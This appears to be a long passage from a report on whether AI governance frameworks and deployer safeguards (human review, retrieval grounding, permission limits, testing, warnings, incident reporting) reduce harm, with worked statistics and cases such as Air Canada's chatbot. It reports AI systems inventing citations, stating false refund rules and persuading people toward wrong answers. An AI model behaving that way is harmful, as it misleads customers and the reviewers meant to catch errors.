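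The experts also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Such mistaken objections are a bigger problem when errors are rare. Suppose the retailer's staff check 10,000 draft replies, of which 100 are wrong, and object at the same rates as these experts. They would catch 44 errors but also flag 990 correct replies. Only about 4% of their objections would be justified, and a manager who sees this may tell them to object less often.

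### What makes reviewers better

Giving people more time may not be enough to stop them from following a chatbot's wrong advice. In another of their experiments, Shaw and Nave limited some participants to 30 seconds per problem. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%), though the limit made participants less accurate overall.

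Payment and feedback had a clearer effect. When participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right, they rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of all advice.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback without the payment. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with a language model that always argued for the right answer with some people and the wrong answer with others. When participants got feedback after each question, they came to rely on the accurate model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the accurate model persuaded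 them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

An employee who approves the retailer's draft replies is usually in the same position as the people who got no feedback, because a customer may complain weeks later and to someone else. The retailer could send each complaint back to the employee who approved the reply, or mix replies with known errors into the queue and point out the errors afterwards. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people found hard to answer unaided, so a reviewer who knows the returns policy well should need less help.

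How the software presents the model's work also matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's two best candidate answers helped them when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. This pattern did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer. Asking a chatbot to defend its answer is a poor substitute for checking it, since Jones and colleagues found that conversations persuaded people much more than one-line hints did.

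Reviewers do better when the software points them to evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court files met the requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. An assistant that cited passages from the file raised their accuracy by 6% and cut the time per requirement by more than 25%. Unlike people solving a riddle, these reviewers had a list of requirements and documents to compare. Colorado's rule that a reviewer must look at the primary evidence is consistent with this result.

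### Errors that one case does not reveal

Even a careful recruiter may be unable to tell that a ranking tool is biased, because the bias appears only when someone compares the rates at which it advances different groups. If the tool advances 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 equally qualified women, each woman's rejection may look reasonable on its own.

The European Commission ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, so for this kind of harm, changing the system helped more than relying on its users. It also concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

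In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the legal scholar Ben Green had already argued against relying on oversight. He surveyed 41 policies and found that people can't perform the checks the policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms seem safe enough to adopt. Agencies and vendors can then blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

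The newer experiments support a milder version of the first objection, because reviewers do catch some errors. The second objection can matter more. Suppose review halves the retailer's error rate, but managers are so reassured that they let the assistant handle three times as many refund requests. Errors that reach customers then rise by 50%. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and a firm can gather such evidence by testing its reviewers.

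People can also behave differently in a real workplace than in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in actual clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help and the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy wholesale from the chatbot. However, the trial did not measure how many errors they would have caught, because it compared their notes rather than testing them with planted mistakes.

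### Grounding answers in approved documents

Grounding a model means making it answer from documents the firm has approved, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. The retailer's supplier cuts the returns policy and product pages into short passages. When a customer asks a question, a search program finds the passages that match it best and adds them to the model's input, with an instruction to answer from them. The retailer can then correct many errors by editing a page, without access to the model.

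The cleanest comparison comes from medicine. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* asked the same models questions from a German guideline on oral and facial surgery, with and without access to the guideline. Access reduced the share of answers with invented content from 42% to 4%, and a smaller test with 20 questions from another guideline gave almost the same result. An automated judge scored the answers. Every question came from a guideline that the search program could consult, but customers often ask things that the approved documents don't cover, so 4% is probably close to a best case.

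Error rates are higher in some legal tests. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight grounded systems on Europe's privacy law and a national civil code, and counted the answers with at least one claim that the reference material did not support. The table shows four of the systems.

| Model | Search method | Privacy law | Civil code |
|---|---|---|---|
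| GPT-5 | Matching words | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 | Matching meaning | 36.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Matching words | 29.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Matching meaning | 48.3% | 32.1% |

The choice of search method, which the supplier controls, changed GPT-5's rate by 14 to 16 points. An unsupported claim isn't always false, and newer models may do better. Das and colleagues also didn't test ungrounded systems for comparison, so their results show how many errors remain but not how many grounding removed.

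Longer answers are more likely to contain an unsupported claim. On privacy law, GPT-5 with word matching made about 18 claims per answer, and only 1.5% of them were unsupported. If errors were independent, 24% of answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.985¹⁸), close to the 20% that the researchers found. At the same rate per claim, 4% of answers with three claims would contain one. The retailer can therefore lower its risk by keeping the assistant's replies short.

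*SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search repeatedly, explains that grounding can also fail when the passages are on the right topic but lack the answer, or when documents conflict. The retailer's documents would conflict if the supplier loaded the new returns policy without removing the old one. Questions with false assumptions also cause failures, and Das and colleagues found high error rates on them. For example, a customer who asks how to use a 60-day return period needs to hear that the period is 30 days.

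Retrieval sometimes makes answers worse. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a comparison of three models on questions about preventive antibiotics. Retrieval lowered the accuracy of two models and left the third's almost unchanged. A firm should therefore test its assistant with and without retrieval instead of assuming that the approved documents help.

For general knowledge, better models may reduce the need for grounding. In the German test, grounding improved accuracy mainly in the weaker models. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that three specialised legal products and ChatGPT scored within four points of each other in an October 2025 test of legal research. Vals AI, which ran the test, found a six-point gap in how well they cited valid sources. Grounding remains useful for facts about the firm, however, because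 even a better model has no information about a returns policy that the retailer changed yesterday.

People can also use grounded tools without adding invented facts to their work. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with a grounded tool, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that work done with the grounded tool contained invented material about as often as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced more. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work.

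### Limits on data and actions

A limit on what an assistant can do does not make the model more accurate. It caps the damage when the model is wrong. Suppose the retailer's payment software lets the assistant issue at most n refunds a day of up to l euros each, with a total limit of T euros a day. If staff discover a fault after d days, the most the retailer can have lost in wrong refunds is:

d × min(n × l, T)

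At 200 refunds a day of up to €50 each, the assistant could pay out €10,000 a day. Limiting total refunds to €1,000 a day reduces the largest possible loss over three days from €30,000 to €3,000, however often the model errs.

A limit is more reliable when software enforces it than when the model is only instructed to follow it. An instruction not to refund more than €50 makes a large refund less likely, but the model may fail to follow it. If the payment software rejects larger amounts, the refund won't go through whatever the model outputs. Limits on data access work the same way. An assistant that can retrieve only the logged-in customer's orders can't reveal another customer's address, because it never receives that address.

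These limits matter more for agents, because small error rates add up over many steps. If each step has a 1% chance of an error, a ten-step task has nearly a 10% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰). *SoK* warns that a false statement from one step can become the basis for the next. A business can let an agent read, compare and draft freely but require approval before it pays, deletes or sends anything, because mistakes in those actions would do more damage.

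No trial appears to have compared harm at deployers with and without limits on a model's software permissions. The case for these limits is based on how software permissions work, and research on basic cybersecurity controls supports it indirectly. But this case requires fewer assumptions than the case for human review, because a limit still applies when nobody notices the error.

An assistant can cause some harms even if it has no permission to act. A patient can take the wrong dose after reading a sentence from the clinic's chatbot, and a court may hold the retailer to a refund that its assistant only promised. A limit also makes honest customers wait while an employee reviews their case. If 300 of the retailer's 3,000 monthly refunds exceed €50, the employee checks about ten a day instead of a hundred, which leaves time to read the order and the policy.

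### Testing and monitoring

Deployers can't see a model's training data, but they can test its answers in their own setting. The best figures on how many do so come from US hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues surveyed hospitals about software that predicts risks such as readmission (*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 2025). This software differs from a language model, but most hospitals that used it got at least some of it from their medical-records supplier.

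| Check, 2024 | Did it for at least some models | Did it for all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

Few hospitals said they did no testing, but 15% did not know whether their models were tested for accuracy and 21% did not know whether they were tested for bias, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology. Only about half of the hospitals replied, and those that did reported on themselves, so the true rates of testing may be lower. The share that tested all or most models for bias rose from 44% to 57% in a year.

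Using 2023 data, the University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them. Hospitals with fewer resources may therefore depend more on their suppliers' tests, which can't cover their particular patients and staff.

The hospital survey covers whether hospitals tested, but not what the tests found or whether anyone withdrew a tool as a result. A lawmaker therefore can't use it to determine how much harm testing prevented.

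Test results also apply only to the version the firm tested. Suppose the retailer asks its assistant 300 standard questions and gets three wrong answers, an error rate of 1%. The developer then updates the model without telling the supplier, and the rate rises to 3%. If the retailer repeats the test and investigates whenever it finds seven or more errors, it has about an 80% chance of noticing the change and about a 3% chance of a false alarm. It would usually miss a rise to 1.5%.

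How often a deployer tests matters as much as the size of the test. With 100,000 conversations a month, the update adds 2,000 errors a month. If the update comes a month after an annual test, customers receive about 22,000 extra wrong answers before the next test. Using a dated model version reduces this risk for as long as the developer offers that version, and a short weekly test catches changes the developer doesn't announce.

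Monitoring should also cover real conversations, because customers ask questions that the tests don't include. Satisfaction scores are a poor substitute for checking the answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who searched with a language model reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate. If the retailer monitors only star ratings, an assistant that promises refunds the retailer won't give may look like an improvement until customers try to claim them.

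### Notices and training

One popular safeguard is a warning that AI can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, randomly assigned 186 medical students to see such a warning or not. The students diagnosed ambiguous cases, then read advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for a different diagnosis. Students who saw the warning changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

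The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and these students were not inclined to trust ChatGPT. They also committed to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, which may be why they followed it far less often than Shaw and Nave's participants did. But Jones and colleagues' participants also recorded a first opinion, and they often changed their minds.

Other studies provide little more support for general warnings. Blanchard and colleagues found that these warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Links to sources helped more, probably because they make answers easier to check. Explanations could make people more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

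The AI Act requires that customers be told when they are talking to a machine, but this may not make them careful. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, who probably argued less skilfully than the model, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that the adviser is an AI.

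Telling people specifically where a system tends to fail is more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which such descriptions helped people find errors in three kinds of task. If the retailer's tests have found that the assistant often confuses the return periods for beds and sofas, its training should therefore include this. A general course on AI literacy is easier to organise, but the Pakistani physicians' course did not stop them from following bad advice.

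### What the frameworks specify

ISO/IEC 42001 requires competent staff, and its list of optional controls includes testing, monitoring, event logs and information for users. NIST recommends tests before and after launch, staff training and a defined process for human oversight. Its Generative AI Profile also suggests checking the sources that a model cites. Both frameworks leave the details to the firm, so a firm can follow either one and still choose the safeguards with the weakest evidence that they work.

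The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they reduce errors or damage.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it helps | What the frameworks leave to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding in approved documents | Fairly strong: large reductions in same-model tests, though many errors can remain | Whether to use it, and which documents to include |
| Limits on data and actions | Strong argument where software enforces the limit, but no trials at deployers | Which limits to set, and how strict to make them |
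| Human review with sources and feedback | Moderate: gains in a few experiments | Almost everything about how reviewers work |
| Local testing and monitoring | Limited: many hospitals do it, but nobody has measured the harm it prevents | Questions, frequency and pass mark |
| Training on known weaknesses | Limited but promising | Content, and whether to test what staff learned |
| Human review of the model's answer alone | Weak: reviewers miss many errors and may not see bias | Whether this counts as adequate oversight |
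| General warnings and general AI courses | Very weak: little sign that warnings change behaviour, and trained physicians still followed errors | Wording and content |

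## What AI incident databases and breach surveys can show

Unlike experiments on safeguards, existing incident databases and breach surveys record things that went wrong at real organisations, but they provide little of the information needed to tell whether compliance frameworks reduce harm. A researcher would need to know which firms had a framework, and how often things went wrong at firms with and without one.

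### How an event gets into the database

The AI Incident Database, online since 2020, is the source researchers use most. It collects cases in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Volunteers and editors find news stories and submit them through a web form. An editor then checks that AI was involved and groups stories about the same event, but no one at the database investigates the events.

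According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The database held 1,365 incidents in total when Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz analysed it in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026).

Incident totals depend heavily on how people collect news stories. The OECD's monitor, which automatically scans news in many languages, found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

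The 55% rise between 2024 and 2025 doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to use. If AI use tripled over the same period, incidents per use fell by almost half. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI failures, and editors may have had more time to look for them.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how heavily an AI incident database depends on a few people. Most submitters send in one story, while a handful have sent hundreds. One of these frequent submitters told the researchers informally that they stop searching for stories about an incident when new articles add nothing or when they run out of time. Seven incidents concern ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire, and Richards and colleagues suspect this reflects the interests of a small team of editors. Nearly all the stories are in English.

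A newspaper is unlikely to report that a furniture retailer's AI assistant misled one customer about a refund unless the customer sues or the conversation spreads online. Rejected job applicants rarely know if an AI model treated them unfairly. Incident databases that rely on news reports therefore miss many of the harms that a framework for deployers is supposed to prevent.

### What goes wrong and who answers for it

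For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) read reports of 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection to find out how generative AI causes harm. They could assign several causes to one incident. The table shows some of the causes they found.

| Cause | Incidents (of 499) |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud with faked video | 198 |
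| Problematic collection or use of data | 86 |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI | 80 |
| False content that the model presented as fact | 56 |
| Use for professional work without proper checks | 23 |

People who fake videos to commit fraud won't adopt a framework such as ISO/IEC 42001, and developers are usually responsible for problems with training data. A deployer's framework is more likely to cover false content and unchecked professional work. These account for at most 79 incidents, or 16%, and probably fewer because some incidents involve both, such as when a lawyer files a document without checking it and it cites cases the model invented. Better disclosure by businesses might also have prevented some of the 80 incidents of undisclosed or unwelcome use.

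Deployers may be able to prevent more than the small share of harm that these incidents suggest. Li and colleagues warn that the press probably over-reports sensational cases such as faked videos, and that employees may conceal their use of AI at work. Harms that build up slowly rarely appear as single events. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone was harmed, the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome, so some of the 499 incidents may have hurt nobody.

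Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports, mainly to learn what happened afterwards. In almost 45% of the incidents, the same organisation had developed and deployed the system, so those incidents are a poor guide to businesses that use someone else's model.

Since 2023 the database's editors have tried to tag official responses from the organisations responsible. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the 163 tagged reports, which covered 48 incidents, did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims or politicians, or a quotation that a journalist had obtained from the company. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. All five promised improvement, but none explained what the organisation had learned or what it would do differently.

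Richards and colleagues found no responses in the group of incidents where businesses or individuals had deployed large language models made by big technology companies. In other groups, some organisations blamed a different firm in the value chain. For example, after a sepsis prediction tool made far more errors at a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said that customers could adjust it.

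The founders of the AI Incident Database took aviation as their model. After a plane crash, investigators can examine the wreckage, the maintenance records and the crew's training, and publish what they find. But a news story about a chatbot seldom mentions whether the business had assessed the risk or limited what the chatbot could do. Researchers therefore can't sort the incidents by whether the deployer followed a framework, or how well.

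### Compliance scores from news stories

Mumtaz and colleagues tried to get around this problem by looking for traces of compliance in the news stories. They removed scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other less relevant cases, which left 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. A program then searched the stories and the database's own labels for signs that someone had met any of nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and Europe's privacy law. For example, words about recalls or shutdowns counted as evidence that the organisation had met NIST's recommendation on withdrawing faulty systems.

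In 77.1% of the 480 AI incidents it examined, one study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires. The organisation's own monitoring had detected only 24 incidents (5%), while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits had brought the rest to light. Of the 24 internally detected incidents, 21 (87.5%) counted as fully or partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 24 of the other 456 (5.3%).

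Mumtaz and colleagues call this the most consequential finding of their analysis, and suggest that firms should introduce internal monitoring before anything else. Much of the gap may come from the way they calculated the scores, which would make it weaker evidence for that advice than it appears. They judged compliance with Article 72 using both words about monitoring and the method of detection, then compared the scores of incidents detected by different methods.

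Suppose, to take an extreme case, that a program marks an incident as compliant if the firm detected it internally or if a story about it contains the word "monitoring", and that 5% of all stories happen to contain that word. The program would then mark 100% of internally detected incidents as compliant and 5% of the others, even if all the firms were equally well run. The actual rule must have been less mechanical, since three of the 24 internally detected incidents weren't marked compliant. But the very low p-value that Mumtaz and colleagues report doesn't make the comparison valid, because it rules out chance but not an overlap between the two measures.

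Their comparison for the NIST framework has less of this overlap, and the gap is much smaller. They rated 95.8% of internally detected incidents as highly or moderately aligned with the framework, compared with 58.1% of the others. Even this gap could partly reflect how journalists reported the incidents. When a company finds its own fault, journalists often learn about it from the company, which is likely to mention monitoring, investigation and repairs in its announcement.

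When reports of an incident don't mention a compliance measure, that is also poor evidence that the firm didn't take it. Mumtaz and colleagues found signs of a data protection impact assessment in only 0.4% of incidents, but companies rarely publish these assessments and journalists rarely ask for them. To account for this, the researchers used a separate category for insufficient evidence, which included 92.2% of the incidents to which privacy law applied.

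The 77.1% figure does not mean that three quarters of the organisations broke the law. Article 72 applies to providers of high-risk systems, not to firms that only deploy them, and its duties had not started when the incidents happened. The database also covers incidents worldwide, many of them outside the Act's scope.

Firms may also find a much larger share of their own faults than the 5% figure suggests. Suppose AI systems at a group of firms develop 1,000 faults. The firms find 900 and repair nearly all of these quietly, so only five reach the news. Outsiders find the other 100, and 95 of those reach the news. The database would show that firms detected 5% of the faults, although they had detected 90%.

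Companies' internal records can differ greatly from news reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents at cloud services for generative AI, where people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Those services have more technical staff than most deployers, and their monitors can detect a crashed server more easily than a false answer about refunds. Still, the contrast with 5% suggests that news reports leave out a great deal.

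Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that 24 is a small number, that firms with internal monitoring may be better run in general, and that the database probably misses problems that firms resolve privately. They also caution against treating the gap as causal. A more useful comparison would show whether internally detected incidents hurt fewer people or ended sooner, which is how early detection should reduce harm.

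Another of their results involves less guesswork, because journalists do report recalls and shutdowns. In 57.5% of the incidents, someone withdrew, suspended or removed the system, typically after the harm had happened and under outside pressure. Withdrawing a faulty system can prevent further harm, but most of these organisations seem to have acted because of publicity rather than an existing process.

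### A survey of breached organisations

Researchers can use surveys to ask organisations directly about their policies, which news stories rarely mention. For IBM's yearly study of data breaches, the research firm Ponemon Institute interviews people at the affected organisations. IBM (2026) covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM sells security products, so it gains if readers conclude that they need more protection.

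ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the study in a trade publication, reports that 68% of the organisations had no AI governance policy in place, up from 63% a year earlier. The total combines organisations with no policy and organisations that were still writing one:

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 41% | 35% |
| Policy in development | 22% | 33% |
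| Policy in place | 37% | 32% |

So the share with no policy at all fell. The two studies also covered different organisations, and Ponemon did not choose them at random. Even with random samples of this size, a change of five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Figures like these tempt people to say that a missing policy leads to breaches. IBM (2025) stated that ungoverned systems are "more likely to be breached". A survey of breached organisations can't support this, because it contains no organisations that escaped a breach. If 68% of breached firms lack a policy, the meaning depends on how many of all firms lack one. Call that share x. Then:

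risk without a policy ÷ risk with a policy = (0.68 ÷ x) ÷ (0.32 ÷ (1 − x))

| Share of all firms without a policy (x) | Risk without a policy ÷ risk with one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 |
| 68% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.5 |

The same survey result is therefore consistent with policies that go along with half the risk, the same risk or twice the risk.

Another survey estimates the share of all organisations without a policy, but its figure isn't directly comparable with the one for breached organisations. Stanford HAI reports that 11% of organisations had no responsible-AI policies in 2025, based on a survey the AI Index ran with the consultancy McKinsey. If 35% of breached organisations and 11% of all organisations had no policy, organisations without one would be more than four times as likely to have been breached as those with one. But the two surveys covered different people and different kinds of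 policy, and McKinsey's respondents may work for larger or more careful firms. Those differences could explain the entire increase in risk.

IBM's study does allow one comparison between groups, and it concerns a safeguard instead of a policy. In the 2026 sample, 21% of the organisations had a security incident that involved an AI model or application. According to IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for their AI, such as limits on who may use it. In the whole sample, 40% had access controls on AI models and data, which leaves 60% without them. If both figures describe the same controls, the share without them among the other breached organisations was:

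(60% − 0.21 × 92%) ÷ 0.79 ≈ 51%

Organisations whose AI was breached were far more likely to lack access controls than organisations that suffered only other kinds of breach. This is consistent with access controls working, but the difference could also have other causes. People who have just had an AI breach may be quicker to call their controls improper, and firms that use AI heavily have more AI systems to attack.

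McKinsey's survey has an advantage over IBM's because it includes organisations without incidents. The share of organisations that said they had experienced an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the share with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. Firms probably used AI for more tasks in 2025, and those with new policies may have started to notice incidents they would once have missed. The policies may therefore have prevented some incidents even though the reported share didn't fall, or they may have had no effect.

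In McKinsey's 2025 survey, a quarter of respondents said that their policies had reduced incidents, up from 17% in 2024. Many of them were probably giving an impression, because so few organisations reported having any incidents to reduce. In the same 2025 survey, 36% said that ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their decisions about responsible AI, and 33% named the NIST framework. McKinsey could therefore compare incident rates between organisations that follow a standard and those that don't. This would be a useful first step, although the selection effect would still distort the result.

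### How many firms a direct test would need

Suppose researchers solved the selection problem by persuading firms to let a lottery decide who adopts a framework. They would still need a very large number of firms, because serious incidents are rare. Let p₁ be the share of firms that have an incident in a year without the framework, and p₂ the share with it. The number of firms that each group needs is approximately:

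n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% if the framework has no effect. Using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size.

If 1% of firms normally have an incident each year and the framework cuts that by a fifth, to 0.8%, the formula gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0079) ÷ 0.002² ≈ 35,000

With 35,000 firms in each group, the researchers should see about 350 incidents without the framework and 280 with it. Chance alone would typically shift the difference between the groups by about 25 incidents. The expected difference of 70 is 2.8 times that, which matches the sum 1.96 + 0.84 in the formula. With 1,000 firms in each group, they would expect ten incidents without the framework and eight with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

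The table shows how the number falls as incidents become more common. The framework is assumed to prevent a fifth of incidents in every row, and the middle row uses the incident rate from McKinsey's survey.

| Incident rate without the framework | Rate with the framework | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | About 35,000 |
| 8% | 6.4% | About 4,100 |
| 10% | 8% | About 3,200 |

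Even 3,200 firms is a lot to recruit for an experiment. The Alberta study of workplace safety could include more than 14,000 certified firms only because the province had a long-running programme and insurance records for every firm. A study that finds no effect among a few hundred AI deployers would therefore provide very little evidence about whether frameworks work.

If researchers followed the firms for five years, they would need about 7,100 firms in each group instead of 35,000, because at a yearly rate of 1%, about 4.9% of firms would have at least one incident in that time. But by then the firms would be using quite different models, and the framework might have changed.

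Researchers could also count errors instead of incidents. The retailer's assistant alone makes 1,000 harmful errors a month, which is plenty to study. Researchers would still need many firms, because a single firm may be unusual for reasons unrelated to the framework. If firms' error rates average 1% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and researchers score 2,000 conversations at each firm, they would need only about 120 firms in each group to detect a fall from 1% to 0.8%.

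That experiment is feasible for assistants that keep records of their conversations, provided that the scorers can recognise a wrong answer. It would not measure harm directly, but a researcher could weight each error by the loss it would cause the customer. It would suit recruitment tools less well, because there is no record of which rejected applicants were good.

Without the lottery, a larger sample would not remove the selection effect. A simple comparison of 35,000 adopters with 35,000 other firms would give a precise but biased estimate.

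### What mandatory reporting would add

If firms had to report incidents to an authority, researchers would depend less on journalists. The EU AI Act will require this for high-risk systems, but only for serious incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these are incidents that involve death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Firms must normally report them within 15 days, but the limit is ten days after a death and two days after a disruption of critical infrastructure.

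A biased hiring tool could fall under the definition because discrimination violates a fundamental right, but someone would first have to discover the bias. A false refund promise would almost never count. Newer reporting laws in California and New York apply to developers of the most powerful models and define incidents in terms of catastrophic risks, so they won't produce data on ordinary deployers either.

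Official reports could contain details that news stories lack. The European Commission's draft form has fields for the product's identity and software version, what went wrong and the likely cause. The OECD has proposed asking how the organisation was using the system and whether people relied on it too much. Researchers could use these details to trace the same fault across several businesses, or to find that systems without a certain safeguard appear in the reports unusually often.

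Authorities would also have to decide what counts as one incident. If a faulty model update makes 1,000 retailers' assistants invent refund rules, that could count as one incident at the developer or 1,000 at the retailers. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. The choice could greatly change a framework's apparent effect, because none of the retailers caused the fault, although some might have limited its effects.

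Some researchers want firms to report near misses too, which the EU's definition leaves out. A near miss at the retailer might be a €500 refund that an employee stopped just before payment. Such reports would show which safeguards prevent harm, while records of harm mostly cover cases where safeguards failed. Statistical tests would also need fewer firms. If adding near misses raised the yearly rate from 1% of firms to 10%, each group would need 3,200 firms instead of 35,000, as long as the framework reduced near misses and serious incidents by the same proportion. That assumption may fail, because a good framework could increase near misses by turning serious incidents into them. The extra reports would also add work for firms and for the authorities that read them.

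Mandatory reports would still mislead if some firms report more honestly than others. In this invented example, certification goes with half as many incidents per firm, but certified firms are also much better at detecting and reporting them:

| | Certified firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Actual incidents | 50 | 300 |
| Share that firms report | 80% | 20% |
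| Reports received | 40 | 60 |
| Reports per 100 firms | 2 | 1 |
| Actual incidents per 100 firms | 2.5 | 5 |

An analyst who saw only the reports would conclude that certified firms had twice as many incidents per firm as the others. Without the numbers in the first row, the analyst couldn't calculate any rate. Analysts therefore need to combine incident reports with a register of deployers that records who follows a framework, which safeguards they operate and roughly how much they use AI. None of the Texas defence, ISO certificates or the NIST framework creates such a register.

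Firms also have reasons not to report incidents, since a report can lead to a fine or a lawsuit, as a published bias audit can in New York. An authority could promise not to punish firms that promptly report near misses, and punish firms more severely if they conceal serious harm.

A compulsory survey of randomly selected deployers would probably be more useful for measuring the effect of frameworks than a duty to report the worst incidents. The United States already collects workplace injury data this way, and Israel did the same for cyberattacks. The survey would include firms where nothing went wrong, which both IBM's study and the AI Incident Database leave out. It could ask when each firm adopted a framework and when it introduced each safeguard, so that researchers could tell which precautions came before an incident and which came after. Inspectors could check some of the answers against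 the firms' logs, as the second team in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.

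## Whether deployers could have prevented documented incidents

Nobody runs a survey of that kind for AI. A few incidents, though, have produced tribunal rulings, official audits or letters from the companies involved, and these often reveal what news stories leave out, such as the rules a firm had and the checks it made. Four questions help in judging them:

1. What failed?
2. Who could have stopped it?
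3. Would ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework have called for the missing safeguard?
4. Did the firm already have a framework, policy or certificate?

Some of the failures below are ordinary security lapses, and others come from poor human checking, an unsuitable use of AI, or the model itself.

### A wrong answer about a refund

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot concerns almost the same mistake as the furniture retailer's. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

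In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal rejected this argument and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's answer. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

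The ruling is weaker evidence about general-purpose models than its fame suggests, because the chatbot may not have used one. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies could already buy access to large language models, but it seems more likely that the chatbot displayed answers written by staff. In that case, someone at the airline or its supplier probably wrote the rule incorrectly or failed to update it.

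Whichever kind of chatbot it used, Air Canada could have prevented the error by asking the chatbot about each fare policy and comparing the answers with the website. Both frameworks would now encourage such a test before launch, but neither existed in November 2022. The ruling also leaves open whether contract terms could protect a company, because Air Canada referred to its terms but did not submit them.

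### Firms that already had the rule

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system it uses to enforce jobseekers' obligations. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books that do not exist. A welfare academic noticed the false citations and told a journalist.

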